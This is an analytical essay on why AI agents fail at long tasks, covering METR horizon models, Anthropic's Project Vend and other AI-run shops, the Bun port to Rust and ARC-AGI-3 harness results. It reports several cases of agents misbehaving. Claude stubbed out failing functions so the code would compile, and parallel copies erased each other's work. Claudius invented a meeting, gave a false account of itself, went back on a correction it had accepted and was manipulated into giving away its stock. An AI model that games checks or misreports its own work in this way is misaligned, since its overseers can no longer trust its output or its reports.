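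Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with length. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then halves with each fixed increase in length, just as a radioactive sample halves with each fixed period. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

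*S*(*t*) = 2<sup>−*t*/*h*</sup>

An agent with a horizon of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily do two days' work. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The model also predicts the 80% horizon, *t*<sub>80</sub>:

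2<sup>−*t*<sub>80</sub>/*h*</sup> = 0.8, so *t*<sub>80</sub>/*h* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32

The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth, so an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes. People did better than the model predicts. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half and more than 20% of those lasting 12 hours. If the risk of failure were constant, they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks. Ord gives 6.25%, but he halved the success rate each time the length doubled, and under his model the rate should be squared. People may be better than agents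 at correcting their mistakes, but the data also pool people of different ability, which would produce a similar pattern.

The table compares the model's predictions with METR's figures. The second row comes from METR's March 2026 recalculation, as reported in *The Ineliminable Anchor*. All three rows use METR's original set of tasks.

| | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
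|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025 figures) | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (recalculated) | 55 min | 18 min | 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

The prediction works well for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but badly for Claude Opus 4.5. Part of the gap may be noise, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over twenty. At the bottom of that range, the predicted 80% horizon would be about 35 minutes, much closer to the measured 27. But the prediction is usually too high. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons that are a quarter to a sixth of the 50% horizons, whereas they would be about a third if the risk of failure were constant.

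### Why the prediction missed

Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution:

*S*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−(*t*/*s*)<sup>*k*</sup></sup>

Here *s* sets the scale and *k* determines how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. The risk is constant if *k* is 1 and falls if *k* is below 1. Ord reports in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that *k* was about 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for people.

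Under this curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.32<sup>1/*k*</sup>. With *k* at 0.6, the predicted 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to 44, which is still too long. A prediction of 27 minutes would need a *k* of about 0.48, between the usual values for models and people. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have a more human-like *k*, but Hamilton's estimate was close to those for other models. Ord was puzzled and thought the cause might be noise.

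A *k* below 1 can mean that agents become less likely to fail as they get further into a task, but it can also result from some tasks being harder than others of the same length. Suppose an agent's risk of failure is constant within each task, with a half-life of 10 minutes on half the tasks in a test and 20 hours on the rest. Over the whole test, its 50% horizon is 51 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.14, compared with 0.32 if every task had the same half-life, because the hard tasks cause failures at short lengths while the easy ones keep the overall success rate above 40% at five hours.

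Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that these curves can't rule it out. No matter how precisely METR measures how success varies with task length, the result is compatible with a risk of failure that rises during each task.

METR's own data suggest that tasks of the same length differ a lot in how difficult they are for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), which Zhao cites, reports that when a model attempted a task several times, the attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if they were independent. A model therefore tends to be either able or unable to do a particular task. The paper also reports that, across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty for AI barely rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks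 that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Repeated attempts can also help show whether the risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of an equally hard two-hour task, since both require two hours without failure. If the risk rises over time, the two short runs are more likely to both succeed, because they avoid the riskier second hour.

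None of Zhao's main analyses of METR's data showed the risk of failure falling as a task went on. For the five strongest models in METR's first data release, the results suggested that it rose, as would happen if errors compounded. In the second release, the evidence of a rising risk disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao kept only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that keeps going, which can't be confirmed from METR's data.

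Opus 4.5's low 80% horizon therefore probably means that some short tasks are hard for reasons other than length. It doesn't measure how well the model recovers from mistakes.

### Tasks without clear feedback

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 features that make real work "messy", such as a changing environment or limited resources. Models did worse on messier tasks than expected from their length, although they had improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks.

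The researchers also read transcripts of 31 failed runs by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by a later model. Models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. But according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they still seemed to struggle when feedback was unclear or when they had to seek out relevant information.

Feedback matters because recovery involves several steps. Suppose an agent is moving a customer's appointment on a clinic's website. After submitting the form, it should expect a confirmation and compare that with what appears, which might be the login page. It then has to work out that the session has expired, rather than that the new time is taken. Finally, it has to change its plan by logging in, checking whether the old appointment still exists and submitting the form again.

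An agent can fail at any of these points. If it expected nothing, it may report success as soon as it has clicked the button. If it misdiagnoses the failure, it may try ten other appointment times in the same expired session. Common sense helps most with the expectation and the diagnosis, because both depend on knowing how appointments and websites normally work. But it doesn't help if the page looks the same whether or not the booking went through. The simulated cook with the unwashed board had the same problem.

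### Tests with surprises and long office tasks

Meta's Gaia2 tests whether agents can handle changes that happen while they work. It simulates everyday apps such as email and shopping. In such a setting, a guest might cancel while the agent is booking a table. Gaia2 has 800 scenarios and 320 variants, some of which add noise such as tools that fail. *ARE* (2025) points out that *Vending-Bench*, an earlier simulation of a vending-machine business, moves time forward only when the agent acts and delivers news once each simulated morning.

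The best model in *Gaia2* (2026), GPT-5, completed 42% of the scenarios on the first try but did badly when it had to act by a deadline. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so this is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. Its trouble with deadlines may come from slow reasoning rather than poor judgement.

OSWorld 2.0, published in June 2026, tests longer work on a computer, with 108 office workflows that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. Agents take more than 250 steps per task on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original OSWorld, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Most tasks involve carrying information between at least two applications or services.

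The headline result was that 20.6% of the tasks were fully completed. If all 250 steps carried the same independent risk, this would mean getting each step right, or repairing it, 99.4% of the time. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists the kinds of failure analysed in the benchmark, including losing track of constraints, missing hidden changes and failing to verify the result. All of these are failures to keep track of the situation rather than clicking errors.

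OpenAI later published a much higher score, 72.6%, but it includes partial credit and so measures something different from the earlier score. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that the benchmark has two scores. Binary accuracy is the share of tasks completed perfectly, while partial accuracy is the average credit per task. An agent could reach a partial score of 72.6% by doing 72.6% of the work on every task, or by completing 72.6% of tasks perfectly and getting no credit for the rest. Its binary score would be 0% in the first case and 72.6% in the second. OpenAI's figure therefore shows only that the agent fully completed at most 72.6% of tasks.

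The harness can also affect the comparison. Most of the official agents could only click and type as a person would, whereas *LongHorizon-Harness* also let its agents run commands directly. Running commands makes it easier to inspect files and may help agents find some errors.

Partial credit matters less to a client who needs a finished product. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of them. That result is from October 2025, so it doesn't show how 2026 models would do.

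### The shop in Anthropic's office

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. They called the experiment Project Vend. The shop had a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the office chat system. People restocked the shelves. Claudius kept notes because the full history of the shop was too long for the model to process at once.

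Claudius lost money, and some of its mistakes were clear lapses of common sense. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge that offered the same drink free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. Another customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

Claudius also failed to stick to a correction it had accepted. It gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When someone questioned this, it agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic attributed such failures partly to the model's training to be helpful, and noted that learning and memory were substantial problems.

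Other mistakes had less to do with common sense. After one employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, orders for metal cubes rose quickly, and Claudius sold them for less than they cost because it quoted prices without doing any research. A person might make the same mistake in a shop with no record of costs. Claudius also told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Inventing plausible details is a well-known fault of language models.

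On 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then realised that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes recorded a meeting with security that had never taken place. Claudius returned to normal after this, but its explanation for what had happened was false, and Anthropic doesn't know why the episode began or ended.

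### What improved the shop

For the second phase, Anthropic replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a customer database, a web browser, reminders and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. The stock system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025).

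One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before replying to a customer who asked for a new product. Its prices rose and its promised delivery times got longer, but both became more realistic. The requirement made it look up information it could have looked up all along, much as a checklist helped models find mistakes in their kitchen plans.

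Adding a manager helped less. Anthropic created a second agent, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Cash also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. It ran on the same model as Claudius, so it had many of the same weaknesses. The two agents sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence". Another new agent, which made T-shirts and other branded goods, was more useful because it had a separate job and left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drink.

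Anthropic made these changes together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the harness and how much from better models. Customers had also grown tired of pressing for discounts. The visible costs probably helped Claudius avoid selling at a loss, since it could see the loss before making the sale.

Claudius still made some mistakes. After a report of shoplifting, it proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the person who had reported the thefts a job as a guard at $10 an hour. This was below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. In another case, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the new CEO agent. Claudius accepted the claim, mistook naming the agent for choosing a chief executive, and announced that a member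 of staff had won the job.

Both agents were also ready to sign a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, until someone told them that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. Hardly any adults know about this law, so the mistake was not a lapse of common sense. Still, a person planning to sign contracts for a business might be expected to ask a lawyer.

The shop also remained easy to exploit. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test Claudius, they manipulated it into giving away its entire stock (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

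### Shops with rent and staff

Andon Labs then tried larger businesses. In 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by Luna, an agent that runs on a Claude model. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that Luna received $100,000, a credit card and two human employees. Andon Labs had signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, so rent alone would use up the money in just over 13 months. The founders said they wanted to learn where such an agent fails, not to build a chain of shops.

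Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported on the shop in April. A Ukrainian summary of that report, bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, puts the shop's losses by then at about $13,000. Luna had ordered too many kinds of scented candle and scheduled too few people for the weekend rush. It corrected the schedule after discussing it with the team, so staff again had to point out the problem.

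In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it had written, and that someone had to remind it. Lateness that frequent is easy to notice and clearly needs a response. Luna's difficulty, like Claudius's with discounts, was keeping a decision in force over many weeks.

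*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes how Andon Labs put Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, in charge of a café. Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. When the baristas objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. To avoid the problem of fresh tomatoes spoiling, it ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The staff put its odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

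These are lapses of common sense. The café lacked something as basic as a stove, and both of Mona's fixes ignored a further condition that any cook would know. The orders went through without an error message, so only the baristas could tell that something was wrong.

The businesses' finances are weaker evidence. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) reports that the café had taken in more than $5,700 since mid-April but had less than $5,000 of its budget left. In September, a visitor to Andon Market found no customers, and Slashdot relayed a report that the shop was losing money fast. But many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers, and Andon Labs had no human-run shop for comparison. The agents also depend on people for more than physical work. Andon Market's employees legally work for Andon Labs, whose staff handle personnel matters.

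### Half a million lines of code in 11 days

Agents can recover from a very large number of errors when something reliably exposes the errors. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust, another programming language. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. With one engineer in charge of up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, it took 11 days and about $165,000 of computing.

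Sumner first had Claude write a guide to the translation and try it on three files. Claude then translated all 1,448 files. For each change, one copy of Claude wrote the code and two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the change was wrong.

Even after this review, none of the program worked. The compiler, the software that turns code into a runnable program, found about 16,000 errors, which Sumner divided among the copies of Claude. The next step was to run Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May, Bun passed all its tests on the six types of system it supports, and Sumner merged the new code.

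Here, recovering from errors mattered more than avoiding them. Claude's first version was full of mistakes, but each compiler error or failed test showed where to look, and a bad change was easy to undo. The old program also defined what the new one was supposed to do. Claudius had no equivalent test to catch mistakes such as selling Coke Zero next to a fridge of free drinks.

Some errors still needed Sumner's attention. Early on, copies of Claude sharing files ran commands that hid or erased one another's work, and he had to forbid those commands. Later, when he asked Claude to make every part of the program compile, it replaced faulty functions with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. Claude also wrote long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours. Sumner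 monitored the work on most of the 11 days, and he usually corrected the instructions rather than the code.

The tests didn't catch everything either. Sumner lists 19 known faults that the translation introduced, all of which his team has since fixed. In one case, a check written in Zig also updated a list of files. The equivalent check in Rust runs in test versions but not in the version users receive, so the list was no longer updated there. In another, Claude left a temporary value of 64 where the original had 2,048, which cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

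Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a version of Bun that its developers had not yet released. This gives some outside support to Sumner's claim that Claude Code had switched to the new Bun in June, although the version number isn't evidence of the code's quality.

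The port used an early version of Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model than the ones in Project Vend, so feedback alone doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. But the limits of feedback also showed within the Bun project, where Claude repaired thousands of errors that the compiler and tests detected, while the empty functions remained until Sumner changed the instructions. Bun's developers had also written the tests before the port began, whereas an agent running a new shop has no past decisions to check its own against.

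## Working out how an unfamiliar environment behaves

The copies of Claude that translated Bun had the old program as a guide to what the new one should do. Sometimes an agent has no such guide, because the obstacle follows rules the agent has never encountered. Suppose a boat comes to a canal lock and nobody on board has seen a lock before. The gate won't open, and there is a small wheel beside it.

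A boat crew at an unfamiliar canal lock can start by turning a wheel and watching what happens. If the water in the lock begins to rise, the wheel may be letting it in, or the water may have been about to rise anyway. Turning the wheel back is a good test, because only the first explanation predicts that the water will stop rising. If the crew write down what happens each time, they may later notice that the gate has never moved while the water was higher on one side than the other. They can then test whether this holds at the next lock.

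An agent can follow the same procedure. It tries an action, records what changed, forms a guess, and then picks an action that could prove the guess wrong. The agent can use common sense to choose which guesses to try first, but it learns the rule from the experiment. Nobody needs to list the obstacle in advance, as long as the agent can make a few mistakes without serious harm.

### Where the new knowledge is kept

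A language model's lasting knowledge is in numerical settings called weights, which don't change while it works. Whatever it learns during a task is in its context, the text and images it processes each time it produces output. If the context records that the wheel let water in, the model can use that fact at the next lock. Researchers call this in-context learning.

When a task outgrows the context's size limit, the harness has to drop the oldest part of the context or replace it with a summary, which is called compaction. When the task ends, the harness normally discards the context, and the next task starts from the same weights. Saved notes can outlast the task, but they help only if a later agent reads them, and they contain only what someone thought to write down. Luna, the shop manager, forgot its own attendance policy.

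Training can store new knowledge in a model's weights, so the model can use it without looking it up. But this usually takes many examples and can damage older skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore tend to change the weights between versions rather than in the middle of a job, much as Waymo updates its whole fleet after a failure.

### Games with no instructions

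The best-known test of learning within a task is ARC-AGI-3, which the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 turn-based games, 25 of them public and the rest private. Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell.

A model is told only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. In one public game, the player has to carry a symbol to a target before running out of energy, touching markers along the way to change the symbol so that it matches the target. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. The first level is easy, and later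 levels combine the rules learned so far.

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The 100% therefore means that some testers solved each game, though many others failed. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

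The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If *h* is the human baseline for a level and *a* is the number of moves the AI took, the level score is:

*S* = (*h*/*a*)<sup>2</sup>

The baseline is the median number of moves among the people who completed that level, and a cap stops the score from going much above 100%. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so thinking longer between them doesn't lower the score. The foundation wanted to measure how much experience a player needs, and to give almost no credit for trying everything.

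Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15, so a player who fails only the last level can score at most 10/15, or 67%.

### From under one per cent to a full score

Eight months after the launch, the best models had reached the top of the scale. The table shows results on private games, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

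| | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.72% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.09% |
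| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.00% |

Claude Opus 4.6 originally scored 0.25%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The baseline was then the second-best tester, and the foundation changed it to the median in April. ARC Prize lists one November score per model without naming the harness. The GPT-6 score, 99.95%, matches Astra's run with OpenAI's context management, so the November scores probably come from similar set-ups.

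Astra's two September scores come from the same model playing the same games through different harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compacts long histories.

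OpenAI had noticed this effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model could see its past moves and short notes but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra show the same effect. With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the standard harness.

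According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings that any customer can use but rejects a harness built for these games. By that standard, 99.9% is a legitimate result. People also remember their plans between moves, so the Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human test. The standard harness is better for comparing models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the like-for-like figure was 62.7%.

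In one of its runs on the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected AI to remain less efficient than people, even on games that an AI could finish. Astra was much more expensive, though, with its best run costing $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed.

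ARC Prize calls Astra a step change and says it has met the standard set by ARC-AGI-3, but does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

### Notes that a computer can check

On the standard harness, Astra wrote unusually compact notes. One listed the turn number, the player's position and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it also wrote small programs for each game, including one that compared its predictions with what had happened.

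Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a harness around this idea. The model writes its understanding of a game as a program *P* that predicts what the screen will show after each move. If *o*<sub>*i*</sub> is the screen before move *i* and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> is the move, the program fits the evidence when:

*P*(*o*<sub>*i*</sub>, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>) = *o*<sub>*i*+1</sub> for every recorded move *i*

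This leaves out the program's own memory of earlier moves. The harness replays the full history and reports every wrong prediction, so a new guess can't contradict something the model had already learned without being noticed. The model can then search for a plan inside the program without using any moves. When it carries out the plan, the harness compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch. In the canal example, the crew would stop as soon as turning the wheel failed to raise the water.

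The researchers tested four model configurations on the 25 public games. The configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% on ARC Prize's basic harness, between 45.4% and 62.3% in ordinary programming tools such as Claude Code, and between 86.1% and 99.2% in Schema. Claude Fable 5 got the highest score, 99.2% in Schema, compared with 58.7% in Claude Code.

To find out which parts of the harness mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten games that take people the most moves. The full harness scored 72.9%. Replacing the program with prose notes lowered the score to 58.8%. Learning the rules also depended heavily on noticing failure, as the score fell to 52.4% without the stop at the first wrong prediction. In one game without that stop, the model played as if it could use a refuelling station more than once. It continued for 42 moves after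 its first wrong prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

These results need some caution, because the public games are easier than the private ones and anyone designing a harness can study them. In March, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. Schema is less likely to be tailored to particular games in this way, because it did well across all 25 games and on two other tests.

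### Whether the models can handle novelty

Scores may have risen because the models have become better at learning unfamiliar rules, or because developers have trained them on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a company could have a model generate and solve millions of lookalike tasks, and argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC tests. The private games are meant to reduce the problem, since their rules overlap little with those of the public games.

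There is some reason to suspect that Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 on games of this type. Anthropic developed the model after the format had become public, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it gained much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. On a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, so it must have recognised them from training. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below the older Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results fit training on similar games, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

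The evidence for Astra is better. DiG-bench, published in August 2026, uses games made of short strings of letters and symbols. The rules and the way to win are hidden, and the player loses lives for wrong answers. The games look nothing like ARC-AGI-3, and Astra came out only weeks after the benchmark was published. Astra won 19 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and maximum reasoning, and all 21 in Schema.

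Leading models can learn the hidden rules of an unfamiliar game in one sitting and then play it about as efficiently as people do, so the claim that AI cannot cope with anything new is no longer tenable. Not every current model can do this. On ARC Prize's list, Claude Haiku 5.5 scores 2.82% and DeepSeek's best entry scores 5.81%, although different harnesses may explain some of the gap with the leading models.

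ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* says that the games, like real tasks, require a player to handle novelty and ambiguity, plan, and adapt. But the games provide more favourable conditions. The same move in the same situation always has the same result, whereas a rusty lock wheel may stick on the third turn. Nothing changes until the player acts. Some games have guards on patrol, but none has people who lie or change their minds, as a real customer might.

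Experiments also do little harm in a game, where a bad move loses only part of a score or a life. An agent can't safely try an unlabelled command on a hospital's records to learn what it does. Players do have to infer the goal of a game, but they know they have guessed correctly when the level ends. Mona got no such signal when it ordered eggs for a café with no stove.

### Training that resembles the job

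The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, offers a general explanation for why models do so well on some tasks and poorly on others. He borrows the idea of the sim-to-real gap from robotics, where it means the difference between the simulation used to train a robot and the world where the robot will work.

The robotics company Figure trained a robot to walk in simulation, collecting what it described as years of practice in a few hours, and the real robot then walked without adjustments. Hammering a nail is harder to learn this way because the hammer shifts in the hand, while a floor stays still. If the simulated friction is slightly wrong, the robot can learn a grip that fails on a real hammer. Lee thinks most valuable robot work is more like hammering than walking.

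Lee extends this to office work. A programming language behaves the same way in training as on the job. In mathematics, software can check proofs written in the formal language Lean, so a model can practise on many problems without waiting for a mathematician to check its work. Most other professions involve clients, colleagues and rivals, whom nobody knows how to simulate accurately. Unlike many people, Lee therefore doesn't expect AI to cause massive disruption in those professions in 2027 or 2028.

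This fits much of the evidence so far. ARC-AGI-3 games are themselves programs, so practice games can be exactly like the real ones except for their rules. The same idea would also help explain why Claude could port half a million lines of code in the Bun project while other agents struggled to run a shop, though the Bun project had other advantages too.

The explanation works less well for skills that carry over from one kind of task to another. Astra, for example, beat specialised robot models on the RoboDojo test. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 64.9% on that test, compared with 29.8% for Astra. It also reports that Fable's robot skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. If so, broad training can replace some of the practice that Lee considers necessary. But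 RoboDojo is a simulation too, and a high score is weak evidence of how a robot would handle a real hammer.

Lee's idea is also easy to misuse, because anyone can look at a success and decide afterwards that the training must have resembled the job. The idea explains something only if we judge the resemblance before we know how well the system does, for instance by asking whether a computer can reproduce the job's results exactly and check them without a person.

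### Learning that lasts

A system that kept learning on the job wouldn't need an accurate simulation, because it would be practising on the real task. This is usually called continual learning, and some observers think the lack of it is the main thing holding AI back.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, spent about a hundred hours building small language-model tools for the show. In a 2025 essay, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, he wrote that the tools were adequate but couldn't improve with feedback as an employee would. By his analogy, nobody would learn the saxophone if each student were sent away after one mistake and the next beginner were given written advice, however good that advice became.

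Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar point when Patel interviewed him that October. He compared a model's context window to working memory, and suggested that people turn the day's experience into lasting knowledge during sleep, a process that has no equivalent in language models. This was one reason he thought AGI was about a decade away.

One reply is that a long enough context makes changes to the weights unnecessary. The ARC-AGI-3 results support this for short tasks. Astra's weights never changed, yet it learned nearly every private game once the harness preserved its reasoning. But those games take most people a few minutes, while an employee may need months to learn a job.

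Better notes could extend this. In Schema, the model reuses its programs on later levels instead of working out the rules again. On MazeBench, a maze game in which players collect gems, this let Astra keep making progress over tens of thousands of moves and match the median of the top 50 human players. On DiG-bench, Zeng and colleagues found that Schema cost more than the basic harness on early levels but less on levels 9 to 14, which is consistent with the programs saving work.

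A third reply is that agents trained in more kinds of environment will have less to learn on the job. An agent that has practised in a thousand simulated offices may need only an afternoon to learn how a real one works. Opus 5's results on Witness are a reason not to rely on this alone, since practice seems to have helped it most with the rules it already knew. Lee's argument is a further objection, because the simulated offices would need believable people in them.

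Much of the disagreement is about whether the knowledge a job requires can be written down. The rules of a grid game can be, which is why a program captures them so well, and so can the fact that a café has no stove. The saxophone player's control of her breath mostly can't, and Patel would say the same of an editor's sense of which clip will hold an audience. When knowledge can be written down, software agents have an advantage over people because a thousand copies can read the same notes within seconds, although they can also all copy the same mistake.

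## Knowing when to stop or ask

An agent that learns by trying things also has to know when to stop trying. Suppose someone sends a new colleague to fetch a chair from a storeroom, and the door won't open. If damp has swollen the wood, the colleague should push harder. If the door is locked, someone has probably decided who may go in, and the colleague should find that person. A hard enough shove might open either door, so the colleague needs to know why people fit locks to tell the two cases apart. The colleague should still break down a locked door if there is smoke and shouting behind it.

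Software agents encounter both kinds of obstacle. An agent should usually try again when a web page fails to load, but not when it is refused access. But the refusal may only mean that a session has expired, in which case the user would want the agent to log in again. A list of error messages can't settle every case, just as a list of conditions can't guarantee that a rowboat will get across a river.

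An agent can continue when it should stop, or stop when it should continue. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, an agent that never forces a door will also fail to open doors that are only swollen and need a hard push.

### When a question is worth its cost

An agent that is unsure can ask. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead would be a mistake, *H* the harm if it is, and *c* the cost of interrupting someone. The agent should ask when:

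*p* × *H* > *c*

Suppose an agent handles refunds, asking staff a question costs $5 of their time, and a wrong refund costs $400. The agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5/400, or 1.25%. If a wrong refund costs only $20, it should ask only when that chance is above 25%.

Suppose the agent must decide 100 of the $400 refunds. Eighty are routine, each with a 0.5% chance of a mistake, and 20 are odd, each with a 25% chance. The table assumes that an answer always prevents the mistake. All the figures are invented.

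| | Questions | Cost of asking | Expected harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | $0 | $2,160 | $2,160 |
| Always asks | 100 | $500 | $0 | $500 |
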